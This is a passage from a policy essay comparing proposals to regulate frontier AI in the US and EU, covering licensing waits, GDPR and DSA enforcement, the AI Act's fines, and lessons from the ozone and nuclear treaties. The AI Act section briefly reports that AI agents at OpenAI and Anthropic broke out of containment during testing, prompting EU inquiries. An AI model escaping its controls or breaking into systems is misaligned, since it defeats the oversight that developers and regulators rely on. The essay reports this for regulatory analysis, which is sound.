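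The waiting period is the most specific of these, and an outsider with access to the company's records could check it. It might not slow development much. If each new model had to wait 90 days before helping with the next, developers could still go through four generations a year, or six if the wait were 60 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, calls the proposed periods "too fast". Amodei would presumably reply that regulators could extend them, and that people need the time mainly for testing. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, more fundamentally, that nobody knows how to judge reliably what a model might do later, so a licensing system could officially approve dangerous work.

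Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and barred the government from blocking a model unless catastrophe was imminent. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should override state laws only with rules at least as strict. Bullock concludes that Anthropic's whole lobbying record fits a company that wants as little oversight as possible. That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while other developers were resisting state rules. But he proposes a fair test, which is to write the law that Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

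OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how far AI can surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind.

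OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds by combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text, but it is a less convincing measure of danger. Later training or better software tools around a model can make it much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI also wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models, which seems closer to the real problem.

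Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train or modify a system that used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The act would permanently ban superintelligence. People who recklessly broke some provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, The Standard reports.

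| Proposal | When a developer must wait or stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary |
| Amodei | For 60 to 90 days before a model helps build successors, and whenever it fails a safety test | Government, using independent testers |
| Altman and Brockman | At each capability threshold, until safeguards are good enough | Shared standards, still to be agreed |
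| Sanders and Casar | Immediately, until a new department is ready, and permanently for superintelligence | The new department |

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has a clear threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a training run. The permanent ban is less specific. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) includes the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured computer systems without permission in its list of the bill's signs of superintelligence. Existing models would qualify if either ability were enough by itself. The penalties would deter people in the United States but wouldn't bind a developer in China, which is Amodei's main objection to a pause. Trump would almost certainly veto the bill, so its main effect for now is to make the other proposals look moderate.

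By early December, Congress had not agreed on which ideas to adopt, whether to override state laws, or even which committees should be in charge, according to AP and Lau et al. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

The FTC can act against AI developers without new legislation from Congress. In September an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. But as in the Facebook case, it generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It is also less independent than it was during that case. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both of its Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, who had opposed the Facebook settlement as too weak.

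## The European Union's binding rules

If any government can be trusted to regulate technology companies, the European Union should be a good candidate. Its laws cover companies that serve its roughly 450 million residents, wherever those companies are based, and set fines as a share of worldwide turnover. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered personal data since May 2018. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms, and the AI Act covers AI. The GDPR and DSA have been in force long enough to compare the powers they give regulators with how regulators have used them.

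### Privacy and the Irish bottleneck

The GDPR goes further than the law the FTC asked Congress for in 2000. A company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use people's data, and must let them see the data it holds about them. Fines for serious violations can be up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the FTC, European authorities can fine a company for its first offence.

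A company active across the EU could have had to answer to 27 national authorities, so the law gives it a lead authority in the country of its main European establishment. A cross-border case works like this:

1. Someone complains to their own country's authority, which passes the case to the lead authority.
2. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision.
3. The other authorities concerned have four weeks to object.
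4. If they can't settle their differences, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, makes a decision that binds the lead authority.

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X all have their European headquarters in Ireland, which offered low corporate taxes and an English-speaking workforce. Ireland, a country of about five million people, therefore became the main privacy regulator for most of the largest internet companies.

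| Irish case | Started | Decided | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, legal ground for personalised advertising | May 2018 | December 2022 | €390 million |
| Facebook, stolen login tokens | September 2018 | December 2024 | €251 million |
| WhatsApp, information given to users | December 2018 | September 2021 | €225 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the US | August 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion |
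| TikTok, data transfers to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | €530 million |

The quickest of these took almost three years and the slowest more than six. In the WhatsApp, advertising and US transfer cases, the Board overruled the Irish regulator. Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million and not fining Meta for its US transfers, but the transfer case ended in the largest GDPR fine so far. Ireland has an interest in keeping these companies in the country, although its regulator may just have read the law more cautiously. Either way, the other countries' right to object made a large difference to the outcomes.

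Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by the end of 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. At mid-2026 exchange rates that is about $4.6 billion, less than the $5 billion the FTC obtained from Facebook in a single settlement. Companies also don't have to pay an Irish fine while their appeal is pending. Even so, Ireland accounts for much of Europe's enforcement. Ireland and France imposed nearly 90% of all GDPR fines by value in 2025, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*.

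Ireland's Data Protection Commission is getting faster. It concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, 43% more than the year before. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will set deadlines of 12 to 15 months for most cross-border investigations, with extensions for difficult ones. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that the Board has had no dispute to settle by binding decision for two years, which the Board sees as a sign of growing consensus. It could also mean that other authorities have become less willing to challenge the lead authority.

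### What the privacy law changed

The GDPR reduced tracking, but by less than its supporters might have hoped. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, used records from a company that tracks visitors to travel websites. They compared websites in EU countries with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the law took effect, and estimated that it reduced the number of consumers the company could observe by 12.5%. But the remaining consumers became about 8% easier to track over time. The likely reason is that people who cared about privacy had previously deleted their cookies, so they kept reappearing in the data as new visitors. Once they could refuse tracking altogether, the data contained fewer of these duplicates.

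*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 popular websites used. One week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

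Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. A plausible explanation is that website owners feared large fines in May and relaxed when regulators issued few. If so, the deterrence condition applied here too, and the law changed behaviour for as long as companies expected regulators to enforce it.

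The most worrying estimate of the law's harm comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run.

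That figure is probably too high as a measure of overall harm. It leaves out any gains in privacy, and users may have been better off without some of the apps that left. Because the store serves the whole world, the study mostly has to compare the periods before and after the law, and some of the difference may come from Google's tightening of technical requirements for new apps in August 2018. The loss of new apps is still a concern, because nobody can predict which obscure app will become popular.

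Legal costs that force a small app to shut down would have little effect on a frontier AI developer, so the studies are a better argument for exempting small companies than for leaving the largest developers unregulated.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU made the Digital Services Act less dependent on one country. The European Commission, the EU's executive, directly supervises platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms have to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

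The Commission has been slow too. By December 2026 it had preliminarily found breaches in 20 cases but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The first was X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users and that its advertising database was unreliable. X had also obstructed researchers who wanted its data, which made other breaches harder to detect. In 2026 the Commission fined the online shop Temu €200 million and its rival AliExpress €550 million.

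The AliExpress case shows that commitments are weak when nobody can measure whether they are kept. In June 2025 the company made binding commitments to improve its systems, but the Commission later found that they lacked specific targets and outside verification, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. The EU's board of national platform regulators also found that outsiders regularly identified risks that the platforms' own assessments missed.

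Meta's latest commitments are much easier to check. On 30 November 2026 it agreed to let users reach the form for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Anyone with a Facebook account can count the clicks, but the commitments came 31 months after the case began.

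Three days later, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements. Meta had listed them as a risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, and the risk had stayed much the same throughout, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Meta rejects the finding and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% before anyone reported them.

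In November 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that put worldwide revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads at $3.5 billion every six months. According to the document, this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Meta said the leaked documents gave a selective view. At the reported rate, Meta would have earned about $18 billion from these ads since the Commission opened its case in April 2024. If a fifth came from the EU, Meta's EU revenue from them would be $3.6 billion. The maximum fine, about $12 billion, would be more than three times that revenue, but a fine the size of AliExpress's would be about a sixth of it.

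The Commission argues that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. Both points are reasonable, but a careful regulator also gives a company more time to profit from a breach.

### What the AI Act asks of developers

The AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, companies releasing a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to:

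- document how they built and tested it
- give companies that build products on it information about its abilities and limits
- have a policy for obeying copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used to train it

Open-source developers can skip some of the documentation. Companies whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models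 from theft. These duties also apply to developers who release their models' weights openly.

Much of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they are obeying the law, while those that don't must show this in another way.

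Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, when its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta still has to obey the act itself, so by refusing it lost little beyond a convenient way of proving compliance.

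The Code sets some specific requirements, such as telling the Commission's AI Office within five days about a serious cybersecurity breach involving a signatory's model. It is much less specific about how much risk is acceptable. Signatories define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but the AI Office can now challenge their choices.

The EU may struggle to enforce its AI rules without information of its own. In an open letter, three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

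### The price of a breach

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the EU market. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

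For Meta, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $6 billion. Suppose Meta could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model before finishing the required risk assessment. If the Commission always imposed the maximum, the fine would deter Meta as long as the chance of detection was above one in three.

But regulators seldom impose the maximum. Meta's record GDPR fine of €1.2 billion was about 28% of the legal maximum. The same share of the AI Act's maximum would be about $1.7 billion, so releasing the model early would be profitable even if Meta were certain to be caught.

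The maximum fine is also a weaker deterrent for a fast-growing developer, because it depends on the previous year's turnover. If revenue has tripled since then, the maximum is 1% of current revenue. A start-up with a valuable model and almost no sales would face a fine of at most €15 million, which might matter little to its investors.

Withdrawing a model from the market is the stronger threat because it would cut off the developer's European income from that model. The Commission wouldn't have to wait for a disaster to do this, just as the NRC didn't wait for one at Peach Bottom. But the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That makes sense while everyone is learning, as long as developers believe stronger measures will follow.

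### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported on them on 26 August.

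One set of requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data and hadn't joined the informal dialogues. The duty to publish had begun a year earlier for new models. This kind of breach is visible from outside the company, and the number of companies suggests that many had been waiting for enforcement to start.

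Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", although lawyers have described them as binding. Under EU law, companies can often decline a simple request and risk a fine only if they give a misleading answer. But the AI Act also allows fines when a model developer fails to comply with a request.

The summer's break-ins are a harder test of the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, Foo (2026) reports, so the reporting duty seems to have had some effect. In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It followed up in November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal cases that month or in January.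 By then it had sent only information requests and had fined nobody under the new powers.

The legal position is uncertain. The act exempts some research, and the break-ins happened during testing. But developers of models with systemic risk must also deal with risks that arise during development, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out. The companies could also argue that the incidents took place before the Commission could impose fines, although their duties already applied.

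The AI Office has few people for this work. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The office then announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). If all 38 work on general-purpose models, the total is 78. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030. An independent panel of 60 experts also advises the office.

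Cases may still take years. Draft rules from October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This would stop companies from escaping a fine by delaying a case. But frontier developers replace their models within months, so if a decision took as long as Ireland's TikTok case, hardly anyone would still be using the model it concerned.

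### The Omnibus delay

A week before the new powers began, the EU postponed another part of the AI Act. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing had been due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the act, moved them to 2 December 2027. It moved the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts to 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't affect the rules for general-purpose models.

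Supporters had a good practical argument. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the law were also set up late. Companies would have had to guess what the law meant, often with no authority to ask. The Commission also wanted simpler rules to help European companies compete.

Opponents replied that the delay rewarded slow preparation and left people without protection for longer. For example, someone rejected by a biased hiring system in early 2027 can't rely on the new duties. More than 100 civil society groups called the Commission's wider package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

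The exemption for existing systems makes this problem worse. High-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with some exceptions for public authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the test applies to each type and model, which suggests that a company could keep selling new copies of an old design. The missing standards justify a 16-month delay, but they don't seem to justify exempting a system first sold in November 2027 for as long as nobody redesigns it.

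The same law also shows the EU can move quickly. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X after its Grok tool produced sexualised images of real people. The Omnibus banned AI systems that make such images without consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. Widespread sympathy for the victims helped, as it did with American children's privacy in 1998.

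### Do European rules spread?

Supporters of EU regulation often argue that it protects people everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". A company that can't afford to lose the European market and finds it expensive to run two versions of a product will follow the EU's rules worldwide. Other governments may also copy the law.

There is some evidence of this for privacy. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months afterwards. Even websites that the law didn't apply to reduced their connections to outside technology suppliers. Some of those connections may have disappeared because the suppliers changed, but users outside Europe benefited either way. Brazil and several other countries also passed privacy laws that borrow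 from the GDPR.

With AI, the effect should be strongest for work that a developer does only once. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so if the AI Act leads a developer to test a model more thoroughly or guard its weights better, Americans benefit too. Labels on AI-generated images are different, because a company can switch them on in one country and off in another.

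A company can also delay or withhold a product in Europe. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months after its US launch, and in 2024 it withheld some of its Llama models from European users. This weakens the Brussels effect most for the newest models, since a developer could release a model in America first and finish its European paperwork later.

### Regulating other countries' developers

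Critics often object that the EU is trying to regulate an industry it barely has. Apart from Mistral, nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. They train their models abroad, in facilities that European officials can't simply enter. A developer that never offers a model in the EU may have no obligations to the Commission, even though a model used only inside the developer's own laboratories could still break into a European company's systems.

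The threat to ban a model is also less convincing if Europeans have no equally good alternative. European hospitals and software companies would lose the model and blame the Commission. The American government would probably retaliate. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In December 2025, weeks after the fine against X, his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

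On the other hand, the EU is more independent of the developers it regulates because it has no large ones of its own. A fine against OpenAI threatens few European jobs, while the American government has often treated its developers' success as a national interest. The EU was less independent when a European company was involved. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, after lobbying by Mistral. The proposal failed, but the rules might have been weaker if Europe had had more companies like Mistral.

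Access remains the bigger problem. In May 2026, KFGO reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its models, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. Anthropic later offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission has since gained the power to demand access, but the American government can interfere. That June, it restricted foreigners' use of two Anthropic models. White reports that it had dropped the restrictions by the time members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about them on 14 July. It could impose them again during a European investigation.

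## What treaties on ozone, nuclear and biological weapons achieved

A treaty could stop one government from shutting out another's regulators, but only if governments complied with it. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest study of whether treaties work, and its results are discouraging. Hoffman and colleagues searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that used statistics to measure a treaty's effects. They could pool the results of 82 of these, which gave 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

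Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no significant effect, and a few may have done harm. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, since they face few consequences for breaking them.

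The team also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement seemed to help. Poirier told Nautilus that enforcement means a specific sanction or other consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. This result fits the deterrence condition from the first section.

The review can't show that enforcement caused the better results. Governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply, so treaties with penalties may have had more willing members from the start. Governments also choose which treaties to join. When Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) planned the review in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, they acknowledged that researchers can't assign treaties to countries at random.

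Another weakness is how the team pooled the studies. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and carbon emissions, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Suppose one treaty cut pollution by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 points, and another cut it by 40%, with a standard error of 40 points. The first scores 4 and the second scores 1, although the second may have done far more good. A low score can therefore mean either that a treaty failed or that nobody could measure its effect precisely.

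The review also covered only treaties with more than two members, so it left out the agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which lasted until 2019, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. The average result across the review's 53 treaties is a good reason to doubt a new one, but the details of individual treaties better explain why some held.

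### Treaties that members gain by keeping

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) argues that treaties have to be self-enforcing because no world authority exists to enforce them. Each member must do better by keeping the treaty than by breaking or leaving it, given how the other members would respond.

Suppose ten countries pollute the same air. Cleaning up costs a country 5.5 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten clean up, each gets 10 − 5.5 = 4.5. A country that quits while the others keep cleaning up gets 9, so each has a reason to quit, and a treaty among all ten does not last.

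A group of six is stable. Each member gets 6 − 5.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other five would lose 0.5 each by carrying on, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing. But a seventh country won't join, because it gets 6 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. Even if a hundred countries share the air, the stable group is still six, so the treaty achieves almost nothing. Barrett's own models are more elaborate, but they also imply that such agreements can do little when very many countries are involved.

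Trade restrictions can change the result. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and trade with each country is worth 1. Once seven of the ten countries have joined, an eighth loses 7 by staying out. If it joins, it loses 6.5, made up of 2 in trade with the two remaining outsiders and a net 4.5 from cleaning up. So it joins, and the last two have even more reason to follow. With only six members, a seventh would lose 7.5 by joining and 6 by staying out, so nobody else joins. A treaty of this kind has a tipping point, which its founders have to reach before the threat of lost trade persuades others to join.

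Trade treaties are the easiest to enforce because one country can punish another directly. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against it. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, which had decided the previous presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, just before the European ones were due to start. Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the threat was enough. But even this system can break down. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

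Clean air is harder to protect this way, because a country can't pollute only the neighbour that broke the rules. Barrett argues that an environmental treaty has to attract enough members, make them comply and demand enough of them to solve the problem. Negotiators who improve one of these often weaken another. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, Canada and Japan agreed to stay only if they could count more of the carbon their forests absorbed. This concession kept them in the treaty but reduced what it achieved.

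### Why the ozone treaty held

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed first to cut production and later to end it. The treaty worked for several reasons that reinforced one another:

1. *Few producers.* A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments had few factories to control.
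2. *Available substitutes.* The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements. The treaty closed one market for them and opened another.
3. *Limits on trade.* Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. As membership grew, outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell.
4. *Money for poorer countries.* From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs of complying. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett.

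The fund mattered because the threat alone didn't persuade everybody. India had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first resisted joining, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Developing countries also got more time to reach the same final limits as rich ones.

The trade ban was credible partly because members would gain by using it. If a factory could move to a country outside the treaty and export its CFCs back, members would pay to cut their own CFCs and still suffer the damage. The treaty therefore limited each country's consumption (production plus imports minus exports) as well as its production. Members never had to carry out the threat. They had also planned to ban goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as some electronics, but experts concluded that customs officers couldn't identify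 them. Dropping this ban was sensible because an unenforceable rule might have weakened the others.

Kyoto lacked almost all of this. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could demand an easier target for that period, which let it decide how severe the penalty would be. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target, and in 2011 it announced it was leaving.

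Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol made a difference. India, for example, would probably have built more CFC factories without the treaty and its fund. Some economists have argued that the treaty merely committed countries to what they would have done anyway. This argument has some merit, since the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a government that expected many deaths from skin cancer had good reason to act alone.

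The ozone problem was also unusually easy to solve, because ozone loss harms every country and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. Barrett concedes that the starting conditions were favourable but says protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

### How scientists caught the illegal CFC-11

All members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop producing CFC-11, which is used to make foam, by 2010, and they officially reported that they had. But by 2013 the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been, and in 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA concluded that somebody was probably making it again. CIRES, a research institute that works with NOAA, calls this the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

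Scientists worked this out without visiting a factory. Two networks measure CFC-11 at 13 remote places around the world. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere breaks the gas down at a known rate, so

*new emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed.*

The atmosphere holds roughly 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and loses about 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, about 50,000 tonnes must have been emitted. Some of these emissions are legal, because old foam and cooling equipment slowly leak. A rise in emissions after production has supposedly ended is much harder to explain by legal sources alone.

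To find the source, researchers used wind records to trace polluted air that reached two monitoring stations in East Asia. They attributed at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Changes in two related chemicals, one an ingredient of CFC-11 and the other usually a by-product of making it, also pointed to new production there. A campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, separately reported that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas.

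HVAC&amp;R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that China's environment ministry disputed the scientists' findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties. Emissions then fell quickly. The table's figures, in thousands of tonnes a year, are from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021).

| Period | Worldwide emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
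|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the increase | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017, during it | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

CFC-11 emissions returned to earlier levels before the pandemic, so the pandemic's slump in industry can't explain the decline. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) think the likely cause was stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere.

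Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, far too little to account for the emissions. Nobody identified the other regions responsible, because the monitoring networks have gaps. Emissions in 2019 may still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what old equipment should have leaked. Foam made during the years of illegal production will also keep leaking, though Montzka and colleagues expect little harm to the ozone layer if production stays down.

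Outside evidence was enough to make the Chinese government enforce its existing ban on producing CFC-11, even though other countries imposed no trade sanctions. This seems to contradict Hoffman and colleagues' finding that transparency doesn't help. But the government had little to gain from protecting some foam makers, and doing so would have put its reputation at risk. The same evidence would probably have had less effect if the government had ordered the production itself.

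Detection was also slow. Emissions rose after 2012, but scientists did not announce the problem until 2018. That was soon enough for ozone, because the damage builds up over decades.

### The nuclear bargain

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, may be one reason. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Other members give up the right to nuclear weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but they have not disarmed, and many other members resent that.

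The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, checks that members without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium to make them. Its basic method, known as safeguards, is bookkeeping. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. At each plant they compare

*opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.*

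A plant's starting stock of plutonium, plus what it receives, minus what it ships and what it has left, should be zero. If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 108 kg, then 2 kg is missing. But measurements are never exact. A 1% error on the 800 kg would be 8 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, so inspectors also need cameras and seals to detect removals that the measurements could miss.

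#### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Bookkeeping also can't reveal material that a country never declared. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found its declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, both at other sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors didn't enter. The IAEA had the right to ask for special inspections but had never used it to look for a hidden site. It learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the war and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers.

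The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment, and let inspectors visit more sites at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the cloths for tiny particles of uranium. In 2003 such samples revealed enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop, even though Iran had renovated it before letting inspectors take samples. But the protocol is voluntary. About 140 countries have brought it into force, while some of the most worrying ones have refused or stopped applying it.

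#### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted, but it refused to let the IAEA examine two suspicious sites. After a decade of crises and a deal that collapsed, it expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

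CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty, and that no country has built a weapon while under its safeguards. That is a strong record, but the second claim is a little generous, because American intelligence thought North Korea might have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs while it was still a member. The treaty also lets members withdraw with three months' notice, so a country can acquire nuclear technology legally and then leave.

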